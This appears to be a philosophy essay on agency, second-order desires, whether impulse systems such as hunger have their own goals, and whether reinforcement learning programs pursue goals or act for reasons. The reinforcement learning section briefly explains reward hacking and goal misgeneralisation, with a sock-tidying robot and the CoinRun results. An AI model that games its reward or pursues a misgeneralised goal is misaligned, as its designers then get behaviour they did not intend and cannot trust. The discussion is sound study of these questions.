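Frankfurt thought that being a person takes more than guiding one's movements. In a 1971 essay that Watson reprints, he looked for the difference between people and other animals in the structure of the will. Ruth's desire to eat the sandwich is a *first-order desire*. If she wants to have or not to have that desire, she has a *second-order desire*. If she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her, she has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*.

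Some second-order desires aren't volitions. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug in order to understand patients better, but definitely not want to take it.

Frankfurt called a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*. He counted all very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, and thought that adults sometimes act wantonly too. A wanton can deliberate about how to get what it wants, and put off one desire for the sake of another, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

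He illustrated the idea with addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible:

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. He can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will.
- The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to avoid it, but he has no stake in which desire wins.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving, and would try to revive it if it faded.

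The willing addict's will isn't free, because he would take the drug even if he didn't want to act on his desire for it. But Frankfurt thought he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own.

Ruth could eat Tom's sandwich in any of these ways, and an observer might not be able to tell which. Even a long hesitation would prove little, because a wanton with conflicting desires can hesitate too. This makes it hard to test the premise that creatures of impulse can't step back from their desires. A dog that waits before taking food may only be afraid. An animal that hid food from itself to avoid being tempted later would be much better evidence, because it would be trying to control its own desires.

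The wanton also shows that the argument denies creatures of impulse little of what we ordinarily call rationality. A wanton could plan a burglary very well, but according to Frankfurt, it does not care whether its desires are worth having.

Watson objects that a second-order desire is only another desire. If Ruth wants the sandwich and also wants not to be moved by her hunger, nothing yet explains why the second desire is more her own than the first. She might not care whether it prevails, in which case she would be a wanton about her second-order desires. Adding a third-order desire would only raise the same problem again.

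Frankfurt anticipated an objection like this, and said that when someone commits herself *decisively* to a desire, no further question about higher orders arises. Watson thinks this either stops the series arbitrarily or amounts to admitting that the commitment matters rather than the desire's order, and a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. Ruth is more likely to ask whether it would be all right to eat Tom's sandwich than whether she wants her hunger to move her to act.

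This is a convincing account of how people usually deliberate. Watson therefore identifies a person's point of view with her values, which are roughly the aims and principles she would defend in a cool and honest moment. She can reject some of these values, but only by relying on others. Still, someone could have indoctrinated her into all of them, and Watson acknowledges that this is as much a problem for his account as for Frankfurt's.

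### The agent who disappears

On the standard account of action, Ruth's desire for food and her belief that there is some in the fridge cause her arm to move. David Velleman worried that this account leaves out Ruth herself, because her mental states cause the movement and she seems to be only the place where this happens.

Velleman's own solution was that the part of the mind that does the agent's job is the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever motive has the better reasons behind it. Watson's objection seems to apply to this desire too, since it is one more desire, but Velleman had a better reply than Frankfurt did. Ruth can step back from her hunger or her wish to be honest, but she can't step back from the desire to act in accordance with reasons and still assess her motives, because that desire is what makes her assess them. This shows that she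 couldn't deliberate without it, but perhaps not that everything the desire brings about counts as her own action.

McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, thinks that Velleman and others are wrong to start with agents who reflect, because the same question arises about bears and giraffes. If hunger and a smell cause a dog's legs to move, we can ask why this counts as the *dog* walking to the fridge. Appealing to reflection won't answer that question for an animal that doesn't reflect.

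McAdam answers by comparing an animal to an American football team. When a player carries the ball into the end zone, the whole team scores, because the rules give each player a role in what the team is trying to do. McAdam thinks an animal's capacity for desire likewise has the role of steering the whole animal towards its good, so the animal itself makes the movements that its desires cause.

This works well for the hungry dog, but the unwilling addict, whose craving steers him towards harm, needs more explanation. McAdam could say that the addict still moves himself, through a capacity that is working badly. Frankfurt would agree that the craving is literally the addict's own desire, but deny that the addict identifies with it. So an end can belong to an agent because the whole agent pursues it, even if the agent doesn't identify with it. The dog can have ends of its own in McAdam's sense,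 whether or not it can in Frankfurt's.

### A layer or a transformation

All this leaves open whether Ruth's hunger is the same sort of thing as the dog's. Korsgaard's image suggests that it is, and that Ruth also has a power to inspect it. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, criticises accounts of this kind, which start with perceptions and desires that have nothing to do with reason and then add a separate capacity to monitor and regulate them. He thinks they face two problems:

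- The *interaction problem* is how reason could engage with such desires in the right way. Ruth's hunger should be able to count in favour of eating, and not just be a circumstance she has to deal with, like a headache.
- The *unity problem* is why Ruth is entitled to think of the hungry animal she oversees as "I" and not "it".

Boyle prefers a *transformative* view, on which having reason changes what desires are. On this view, Ruth's hunger is already part of her thinking about what to do, and when she steps back she makes that thinking explicit. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, also considers the additive picture a mistake, and finds it in much current work on how the body shapes the mind.

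Pendlebury offers a solution to the interaction problem that leaves hunger as it is. If reason in a needy creature necessarily aims at that creature's happiness, and happiness consists largely of satisfied inclinations, then hunger is relevant to reason even though reason didn't produce it. This seems a good solution, but it helps less with the unity problem because it assumes that the inclinations to be satisfied are Ruth's own.

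The transformative view also risks making other animals too unlike us. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues that if other animals don't perceive in precisely our sense, they don't perceive at all. We could say something similar about hunger. When we explain the dog's behaviour and Ruth's by saying that both are hungry, we don't seem to be using the word in two senses. A defender of Boyle could reply that two things can be of the same general kind and still work differently, as walking does in a spider and a dog.

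How an impulse responds to a change of mind suggests how far reason has shaped it. If Ruth reads Tom's name and decides to leave the sandwich, her mouth keeps watering. But suppose she is angry with Tom because she thinks he ate her lunch yesterday, and then she finds it at the back of the fridge. Her anger will probably fade, because it depended on a belief she has given up. The additive view therefore seems more plausible for hunger than for anger.

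## Whether an impulse system within a person has its own goals

When Ruth leaves the sandwich alone but her mouth keeps watering, we naturally say that part of her still wants it. Most people don't mean this literally, but some philosophers and psychologists have. If they are right, hunger is a small agent inside a larger one, with its own goal and perhaps some skill in reaching it.

### The thirsty man

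Plato, in *The Republic*, asked whether we learn with one part of the soul, get angry with another and desire food with a third, or whether the whole soul does all of these things. His argument for parts goes like this:

1. One thing can't do or undergo opposite things at the same time, in the same part of itself and in relation to the same object.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites.
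3. A thirsty man sometimes wants a drink and refuses it at the same time.
4. So he wants the drink with one part of his soul and refuses it with another.

Plato defends the first premise against apparent counterexamples. A man who stands still and waves his arms is both at rest and moving, but in different parts of his body. When a top spins on the spot, its axis stays still while its edge goes round. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls the string back with the other.

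Plato also considers an objection to the third premise, which is that people want only good drinks, so a man who refuses a drink because it will harm him never really wanted it. Plato answers that thirst by itself is a desire for drink, not for good drink. On this view, thirst has an object but includes no judgement that the object is worth having. Reid later described the appetites in the same way.

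The first premise is more plausible for movements than for pulls. A spacecraft between the earth and the moon can't move towards both at once, but both pull on every atom of it. If wanting is like a pull, then one undivided soul could want to drink and want not to.

Plato's argument may also produce too many parts. Someone who wants more cake because it tastes good, but also doesn't want it because she feels sick, has two opposed appetites. Plato would apparently have to divide appetite, perhaps more than once.

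Plato added a third part of the soul, which he called spirit. In a story he tells, Leontius saw corpses by the place of execution. He wanted to look at them but was also disgusted, so he covered his eyes. Then he forced them open, ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. Plato concluded that anger and desire must belong to different parts, because anger can fight desire. He thought that anger also differs from reason, because small children and animals get angry but lack reason.

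### Two motives or two agents

Even if Plato is right that the soul has parts, a conflict between them shows only that there are two motives, not two agents. When someone drives with the handbrake on, the engine and the brake work against each other, but neither has a goal.

Appetite, as Plato describes it, is much more like an agent than a brake is. He says that a thirsty soul tries to get drink, and that appetite is greedy for gain and may try to enslave the other parts of the soul. In a temperate person, he says, all three parts agree that reason should rule. The greed for gain is particularly interesting because money can satisfy hunger or thirst only as a means of getting food or drink.

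A defender of Plato could reply that appetite is an agent because it finds its own means. Suppose a man has given up smoking and notices that he keeps offering to fetch milk, always from the shop that sells cigarettes. He hasn't decided to smoke, but something seems to be arranging for him to be near tobacco.

This reply is only partly convincing. The craving relies on the man's knowledge of where the shop is and when it closes, and he uses the same knowledge when he tries to avoid the place. The example therefore fits equally well with one agent who has two motives and one set of abilities for both. A craving that found a route the man didn't know would be better evidence for a second agent.

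Sigmund Freud's *id*, the unconscious source of a person's drives, is a modern counterpart to Plato's appetite. Freud compared the id to a horse and the ego, which deals with reality, to a rider who often has to guide the horse where it wants to go. The comparison suggests that the id has its own goals. But Freud also held that contrary impulses can exist side by side in the id without cancelling out, which makes it seem more like many agents than one.

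### Little agents inside the head

Explaining behaviour by inner agents may also start a regress. Suppose Ruth finds food because a small agent in her brain wants food and works out how to get it. We then have to explain how the small agent does this, and an even smaller agent inside it would raise the same question. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor recalls how the philosopher Jerry Fodor mocked such explanations with the example of a man who can tie his shoes because a little man in his head follows a rulebook on tying them.

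Dennett's answer, which he defended in *Brainstorms* (1978) and repeats in *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008), was to replace the little man with a committee whose members are all less clever than the whole. Each member is itself a committee of even less clever members. The simplest members only need to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

With hunger, one part might register how much energy the body has stored, another might detect the smell of food, and a third might compare the two signals. None of them needs the concept of a sandwich. If Dennett is right, the regress doesn't rule out goals in a part of a person, as long as the part does something simpler than the person does. But his answer doesn't settle at what level the goals stop.

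By 2008 Dennett thought the word "committee" made the brain sound too orderly. He had come to believe that nerve cells compete for energy and raw materials, unlike a computer's circuits, which are all supplied with power. He called the cells robots without any rich kind of consciousness, but also competent agents in a struggle to survive.

Even if nerve cells have goals of this kind, it doesn't follow that hunger has one. A bank's staff work for their wages, and the bank's goals are different from theirs. Similarly, a nerve cell that helps make Ruth hungry would be seeking its own supplies rather than trying to get her to eat dinner.

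Figdor thinks Dennett accepts a restriction that science doesn't need. A planet rotates, and so do the nuclei of its atoms. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Nobody thinks these explanations are circular, so there is no general rule that a part must have a simpler ability than the whole. This is a good point about rotation, because we have an independent account of what rotating is. Without a similar account of pursuing a goal, we might be right to say that hunger pursues one, but we wouldn't learn much from it.

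### Whether a part can want anything

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it makes no sense to say that a brain wants something. A review of their book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists scientists who have written that the brain believes, interprets, knows, asks itself questions and makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker call this the *mereological fallacy*, the mistake of attributing to a part what belongs only to the whole. We say that someone wants food because she looks for it, reaches for it or asks for it, and her brain does none of these things.

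If they are right, it is confused to ask whether hunger has its own goals. But their reason concerns behaviour, and parts can sometimes behave. Each half of Huxley's divided frog would move about in ways that look purposive. So the important point may be that a brain inside a skull does nothing we could recognise as looking for food, rather than that it is a part.

According to Figdor, Dennett replied that parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of mental abilities. This reply avoids the charge, but Figdor objects that it also protects Dennett's theory from evidence. Whenever scientists found memory in a group of nerve cells, Dennett could say it wasn't real memory.

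Figdor prefers standards that apply at every level. Physicists use the same equations to determine whether a ballerina or an atomic nucleus is rotating. Psychologists have begun to produce mathematical models of abilities such as choosing between two options, and these might provide similar standards. This seems the most promising approach to hunger. We can say what a system has to do to count as having a goal, and then check whether the hunger system does it. Bennett and Hacker would still object to some of the checks, because they also deny that brains represent information, but the disagreement would at least be about more than how to use a word.

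### A part that learns and a part that steers

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an account of what the hunger system does. In *Big picture of motivation* (Byrnes, revised 2026), he divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, and it acquires its contents during the animal's life. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, including those for hunger. Byrnes thinks the two work together like this:

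1. The learning subsystem produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat that sweet".
2. Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors turn the thought into a scorecard. It might show a high chance of a sweet taste soon and a low chance of pain.
3. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about the body, such as how hungry the person is, and rates the thought as good or bad.
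4. If the rating is good, the thought persists and can control what the person does. If it is bad, the brain drops the thought and produces another.

On this account, the steering subsystem strongly influences Ruth but has no concept of a fridge. Byrnes describes it as a fairly simple input-output machine with "no explicit goals for the future". He imagines someone thinking, "I am going to surgically alter my own steering subsystem". Because the steering subsystem receives only the scorecard, it might well rate the plan as very good. An agent with a goal would have reason to resist an operation that might make it pursue something else. The steering subsystem is more like the blue-shooting robot, which did not resist when somebody fitted a colour-inverting lens over its camera.

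An impulse system is more than a simple trigger, because it can respond differently to the same prospect. It might rate the prospect of a sweet taste highly before lunch and poorly afterwards. But a heating system that checks both the temperature and the time of day also responds differently to the same temperature, and this doesn't give it much more of a goal than an ordinary thermostat has.

Byrnes thinks the learning subsystem is not an agent by itself, because it can sustain only thoughts that the steering subsystem has rated well. He compares the two to interlocking gears in one machine.

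Byrnes also rejects the idea that the learning subsystem is the real person and the steering subsystem is the source of alien urges. Someone on a hunger strike for freedom may feel that her desire for freedom comes from her reason or her best self, and that her desire to eat comes from her body. Byrnes thinks that both desires ultimately come from innate drives, and that they compete in the same way as hunger and sleepiness.

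Plato would point out that the contest is unequal, because the hunger striker might give away her food in advance so that she can't give in later, but her hunger doesn't make similar plans to end the strike. Byrnes agrees, and explains that making such a plan requires people to think about themselves, which tends to make them think about how others see them. These thoughts trigger social drives such as pride, which usually favour the strike.

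This explanation is plausible, though Byrnes presents his account as his own view, not as a consensus in neuroscience. His main argument is that a chain of reasons must end in something that simply feels good or bad, and he thinks that feeling must come from an innate drive. Kant's followers would deny this. Even if Byrnes is right about where the desire for freedom comes from, the striker may identify with that desire and not with her hunger. But if hunger does so little planning, that counts against treating it as an agent that finds its own means.

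### A disgusting taste that became attractive

An experiment with salt tests how much an impulse can adjust without new learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats as follows:

1. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted very salty water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea.
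2. Another lever, on the opposite wall, came out before a squirt of sugar solution.
3. Another lever came out and nothing followed.

The squirts came no matter what the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day the salt lever came out again, this time without any salt. The rats went up to it within seconds of its first appearance, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their responses to the other two levers hardly changed.

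A habit could not have made the rats approach the salt lever, because only a disgusting taste had ever followed it. If the lever's stored value was −1 before the injections, it would still have been −1 the next morning. The rats would have needed to taste the salt again and like it before they began to approach the lever.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula that allows such a change. Leaving out later events, it is

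value now = learned value + log κ

where κ measures how the animal's present state affects the cue. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1, and log 1 is 0, so the lever keeps its value of −1. If salt hunger raises κ to 10, the natural logarithm of κ is about 2.3, and the lever's value becomes about 1.3. Simply multiplying the learned value by κ could not have this effect, because a positive number times −1 is always negative.

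The formula describes the change but doesn't fully explain it. If salt hunger had raised κ for every lever, the sugar lever would have become more attractive as well. So κ must depend on what each lever predicts, and the rats' brains must have kept a record of that. Dayan and Berridge (2014) draw a similar conclusion in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. They think the rats remembered which taste went with the lever, not only how bad it had been, and that the new state of their bodies gave that taste a new value.

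Byrnes thinks the rats' predictors indicated "salt soon" both before and after the injections, and that the steering subsystem changed its rating of that signal. An inborn rule that salt is good when the body lacks it would be very useful, because a shortage can kill an animal before it has time to learn this.

Salt may be a special case, however. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) notes that, as far as its researchers know, only salt changes from a punishment to a reward depending on what the body needs. Other needs seem to change how strong an attraction is. For example, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) says that hungry animals find food and the signs of food more attractive.

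### What the rats did not do

The rats' attraction to the lever got them no salt. Dayan and Berridge point out that the lever wasn't salty and that pressing it had never produced salt. They also think the rats would probably have kept responding during training even if responding had lost them sugar or brought them more salt. Hershberger's chicks similarly kept chasing a cup that their approach drove away.

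Salt hunger can even make rats consume something that contains no salt. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which rats drank a bitter or sour liquid with salt in it. Later, when the rats were short of salt, they drank the same liquid without the salt. In the wild, following a sign of salt usually works. Robinson and Berridge mention Kenyan elephants that reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they have found salty rocks. But an elephant attracted to the smoke itself, which never looked for the rocks, would not get any salt.

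The result also seems to conflict with Balleine's discovery that rats must eat a food while hungry before hunger makes them work harder for it. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) suggests timing explains the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt came the moment it went back in. A rat that presses a lever for food still has to walk to the food tray and push open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of a particular taste fade within seconds, while a general expectation that something good will happen can last much longer.

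Balleine's results offer some support for this. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry went on pressing it often when they were full, but they didn't open the flap to get the food. Rats that had learned while they weren't hungry pressed slowly when they became hungry, but they often opened the flap. So their current hunger affected what they did close to the food, but not what they did a few steps earlier. The smell of food behind the flap might also explain this. However, a more systematic experiment in 1995 also found that rats needed to taste the food first mainly for actions further from the reward.

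### Keeping motives from undermining one another

The rats that pressed for food and then left it wasted their effort. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an agent must do more than represent goals and calculate how to reach them. It also needs some means of preventing such waste, because what a system does for one goal can ruin what it does for another.

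Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' respect. If he cares more about their respect, he should leave some food for other people. He shouldn't hold back for ten minutes to impress them and then empty the table while they watch, because he would lose their respect and would also have gone hungry in the meantime. To avoid this, he has to weigh the two goals against each other in a fairly stable way.

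Shea treats this coherence as a matter of degree, since people often undermine their own plans. He also thinks the need for it grows as a system gets better at pursuing goals. A bacterium that only swims towards oxygen has little to coordinate, but a person who can plan a career and a holiday can easily make plans that conflict.

Plato similarly said that a just person puts the parts of the soul in order and becomes one instead of many. But coherence doesn't require reason in Plato's sense. When a sheep leaves its favourite grass because a wolf has appeared, something in the sheep has weighed food against danger.

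### Four tests for hunger

I use "the hunger system" to mean the inborn circuits that register the body's need for food and make eating attractive, excluding the learned abilities they use. The table compares this system with a whole hungry rat on four tests.

| Test | The hunger system | The whole rat |
|---|---|---|
| Does it represent an outcome? | Slightly | Yes |
| Does it vary its means? | There is no good evidence that it does | Yes |
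| Does it adjust when the outcome's worth changes? | Yes, if the body's need changes and food is near | Yes, but sometimes only after tasting the food |
| Does it keep its motives from undermining one another? | No | To some extent |

The first result depends on how we interpret Byrnes's scorecard. A "food soon" signal is a very simple representation of an outcome, because it stands for something that hasn't happened yet and can be wrong, as it was when the lever came out and no salt followed. But the learning subsystem produces the signal, and the hunger system only responds to it. The signal also covers just the next few seconds, so it couldn't guide a search that takes all afternoon.

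A hungry rat can use various means to get food, such as pressing a lever, climbing or taking a detour, but it seems to rely on learned abilities for much of this. Decerebrate rats don't look for food at all, but this isn't decisive, because the operation also cuts the hypothalamus off from the lower brainstem. The salt experiment is more informative, since the rats had a strong new impulse and directed it at a metal lever. Keeping away from the lever on the other days isn't evidence of planning either, because doing so had never prevented the squirt.

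The hunger system is best at responding to changes in what something is worth. The salt rats responded to a need they had never had before. A habit could not do this, and Reid did not allow for it when he called instinct blind. But the hunger system adjusts to what the body needs, not to every reason to avoid a food. If a food has made a rat ill, the rat has to learn to avoid it, and the hunger system can't do that learning alone.

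Testing hunger for coherence is useful even though hunger doesn't have to balance many motives, because the test shows where the balancing happens. On Byrnes's account, the brain's inborn steering subsystem combines hunger, pain and tiredness into one rating. If he is right, the subsystem performs some of the functions that Plato gave to reason, although no single drive within it does.

The hunger system has an end in Wright's sense, since it exists partly because it got food for the animal's ancestors. It has a much weaker claim to a goal of its own, because it changes how attractive things are, and the whole animal then pursues them. This also helps explain why some cravings seem clever. When Frankfurt's unwilling addict thinks of a new way to get the drug, the craving makes the plan attractive, but the addict works it out with his own knowledge and ingenuity.

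## Reinforcement learning systems

If hunger makes food attractive and the rest of the animal finds a way to get it, engineers have built something similar on purpose. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from a number called the *reward*, which measures how well it has just done. Nobody shows it the right answer. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program receives a description of its situation.
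2. It picks an action, at first more or less at random.
3. The situation changes, and the program receives a new description and a reward, which may be zero.
4. A learning rule adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The difficulty is in giving credit to actions that pay off only later. Suppose a game offers a choice between a coin worth 1 point and a door with a treasure worth 10 points behind it. Opening the door scores nothing. One common method, Q-learning, stores a value for each action in each situation, much like the number that could explain a rat's habit. After each action, it corrects the stored value by part of an error, which Butlin gives as

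error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action just taken, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and each correction removes half the error. The first time the program goes through the door, the value of taking the treasure rises to 5, but the value of opening the door stays at 0. The second time, the error for opening the door is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the value of opening it rises to 2.25. This is already higher than the value of the coin, which can't exceed 1.

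### Reward, purpose and goal

In reinforcement learning, the designer's purpose, the reward and whatever the trained program pursues can all differ, so the program's goal is not necessarily to get reward or to do what its designer wanted.

Someone who wants a tidy house might reward a robot for each sock it puts in a basket. If the robot learned to tip the basket out and start again, it would keep earning reward and leave the house in a mess. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this failure, *reward hacking*, from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the trained program pursues something that conflicts with what its training rewarded.

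*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a video game called CoinRun. A program earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned to go right. It did much better when just 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place.

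Another of their programs earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare such programs to people, who tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

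Ordinary training can easily leave such a mistake uncorrected. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a thousand, a program that always runs to the right can still collect 99.9 per cent of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method that trains the program to keep its worst shortfall small instead of its average reward high. This made the mistake less common but did not eliminate it.

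It is less clear that "going right" counts as a goal. Langosco and colleagues test for goals by asking whether a program's path looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a device that isn't optimising anything. A program that ran right and jumped over obstacles might pass this test while following a fairly mechanical rule. Also, the part of their program that chose its moves had learned a direction, while the part that predicted its reward had learned a location.

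### Outputs that change later inputs

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning gives programs goals and that *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from correct answers, does not. The example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After each guess, it receives the right label and adjusts itself to make that label more likely next time. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for action, since it learns to answer "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pandas. But it doesn't seem to be after anything. The argument goes roughly like this:

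1. A system has a goal if and only if it has learned to produce outputs because they help it do well over a whole series of exchanges with its surroundings.
2. It can learn this only if its outputs affect its later inputs during training, and its learning method is sensitive to those effects.
3. Reinforcement learning normally meets both conditions and teaches programs to exploit such effects, but supervised learning does not.
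4. So programs trained by reinforcement learning can have goals, and programs trained only by supervised learning can't.

DQN, a 2015 program, learned to play Atari games at a human level. It is a good test case because it relies on stored values. Its input is the picture on the screen, and its reward is the change in score. If it learns to open a door that scores nothing, this is because opening doors has led to points. AlexNet can't learn anything like this because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

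The argument explains this contrast well, but its first premise excludes some cases that look purposeful. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't generally count, because playing a machine doesn't change the situation the program faces next. Yet choosing the better machine seems no less purposeful than opening the door. It doesn't involve a sequence of steps, but it isn't obvious that a goal requires one.

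On this account, whether a system is an agent also depends on its history. Suppose engineers stop DQN's learning and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy its moves. The two programs now play identically, and neither can learn any more. Butlin says that DQN is still an agent and the copy isn't, because only DQN learned from the results of its own actions. This case is like that of the copied cat, and the same reply seems fair, since we can predict both programs equally well by assuming that they are trying to score.

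CoinRun raises a further problem, because the program's training and its behavior suggest different goals. Training preserved the habit of running right because it led to coins. If the program's goal comes from training, it would seem to be reaching coins, or the reward for reaching them, and the program fails at it when it runs past a coin. But judged by what it does, the program is succeeding at a different goal. It may be best to say that coins are the end, in Wright's sense, for which training preserved the running, but not a goal the program itself has.

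Butlin uses "goal" in a minimal sense, and does not claim that every such program represents a goal or is goal-directed in the sense that psychologists contrast with habit. So the argument can succeed even if DQN, like a rat acting from habit, does not represent a goal.

### Looking ahead

The second argument is about programs that do represent what their actions will bring about. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that programs that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead are capable of something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The conclusion follows if we accept these premises:

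1. To act for a reason is to do something because of a consideration that counts in favour of it.
2. That an action would lead to a good result counts in favour of it.
3. A program that searches ahead works out what its actions would lead to, evaluates the results and chooses an action because of that evaluation.

In the game with the door, such a program behaves differently from one with stored values. Suppose both have learned to go for the treasure. Then each plays a game that starts behind the door, takes the treasure, and loses 10 points instead of gaining them. When the next game starts outside again, a simple Q-learning program will still open the door. The loss lowered the value of taking the treasure, but the value of opening the door is still about 9, because the program has not opened it since. A program that looks ahead will go for the coin, provided it has updated its record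 of what the treasure is worth, and so will pass something very like the devaluation test.

R-Max, an early program of the second kind, keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each situation. It works out the total reward from every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. Because the tables are separate, the program could use the same knowledge of the game to pursue a different end. Hurley treats this kind of flexibility as a sign that a reason belongs to the animal itself.

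AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, also looks ahead. Its programmers gave it the rules, but it learned to judge how promising a position is. Butlin contrasted it with DQN in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026. AlphaGo evaluates positions that the game might reach, and those evaluations affect which move it makes. DQN's action values come at the end of its processing, so they are more like feelings of motivation than judgements that feed into further thought.

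So AlphaGo meets the third premise and DQN doesn't. If AlphaGo plays a quiet move in the corner because it leads to a winning position thirty moves later, that result counts in favour of the move and is also why AlphaGo plays it. This is a good case for saying that AlphaGo acts for reasons in Hurley's sense. Korsgaard would still say that AlphaGo never evaluates whether winning is worthwhile. AlphaGo also can't use its judgement of positions for any end other than winning, so its rationality is very narrow.

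### A reward that someone else chose

Another objection is that these goals belong to the engineers. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) note in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that an engineer supplies a program's reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the program gets. If the goals do belong to the engineers, AlphaGo might be like Aquinas's arrow, and its makers like the archer.

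The obvious reply is that we didn't choose our basic likes and dislikes either. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) addresses their origin, and researchers in the field now usually trace them to evolution.

One could answer that our ends can only belong to us, because evolution, unlike an engineer, has no purposes. An intermediate case makes this difference look less important. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), simulated creatures learn from rewards that evolve as the creatures are born and die. When food was scarcer or changed place periodically, the creatures evolved smaller rewards for moving. Nobody chose the sizes of these rewards, but if an engineer copied them by hand into a new creature, it would learn in the same way. It would be odd if the copying meant that the creature's goals were no longer its own.

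A better reason to distinguish programs from people is that an engineer can still change a program's reward, while evolution has no such continuing control over a living person. But this difference concerns who controls the program, and it would disappear if the engineer lost access.

The reply also assumes that evolution gave us something like a reward function, which is doubtful. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question the assumption that all goals amount to maximising a reward. Hamidi and Deacon think an animal's drives are more like limits to stay within than quantities to maximise. Suppose a day's foraging brings 10 units of food and a 4 per cent risk of death, while a day at home brings neither, and the animal must keep its average risk to 2 per cent. It does best by foraging on half of its days. Now try to express this as a single reward,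 equal to the food minus a penalty p for each percentage point of risk:

reward for foraging = 10 − 4p

If the penalty p is below 2.5, the animal should forage every day. If p is above 2.5, it should never forage, and at exactly 2.5 it makes no difference how often it forages. No penalty makes foraging on half the days the best choice. So our motives may have a different form from a program's reward. But engineers can also build limits into programs, so this difference doesn't show that only our ends are our own.

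### A reward that the program can't question

Even if it doesn't matter where the reward came from, a person can ask whether what she wants is worth wanting, which a program seemingly can't do. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk at the same symposium, Sripada develops this into an argument that reinforcement learners are never morally responsible for what they do. An agent might, for example, have a reward function that gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes.

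1. The designer, or biology, fixes the agent's reward function in advance.
2. If the agent knows what its actions are worth and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese over grapes.
3. The agent can't learn to put grapes first, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns.
4. So an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently do good instead, and can't learn to.
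5. Such an agent is not morally responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada considers several possible solutions to this problem. Putting the agent in a bigger world doesn't change its goals, and adding randomness only makes it less predictable. The agent could have a second reward function for choosing its first, but then the designer would have fixed the second. It could also have the reward "do whatever morality requires" and work out the details for itself. But another agent might start with "do whatever your selfish interests require", and moral reasoning would have no influence on it.

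The most interesting proposed solution compares rewards with beliefs. People who start with very different beliefs can converge on the truth with enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different rewards could converge on the right aims. Sripada answers that a reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we correct beliefs, rather than to the beliefs themselves, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

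This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it does not show that a program has no goals or pursues them irrationally. The agent it describes knowingly and competently goes after cheese, but has no end that it adopted because it saw the end as worth pursuing. If Hume was right about reason, people have no such ends either. Sripada thinks we should take seriously the idea that people are reinforcement learners, but calls it an open empirical question. According to Sripada's *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making and Intersystem Competition*, some critics argue that people often act in ways that bypass value altogether.

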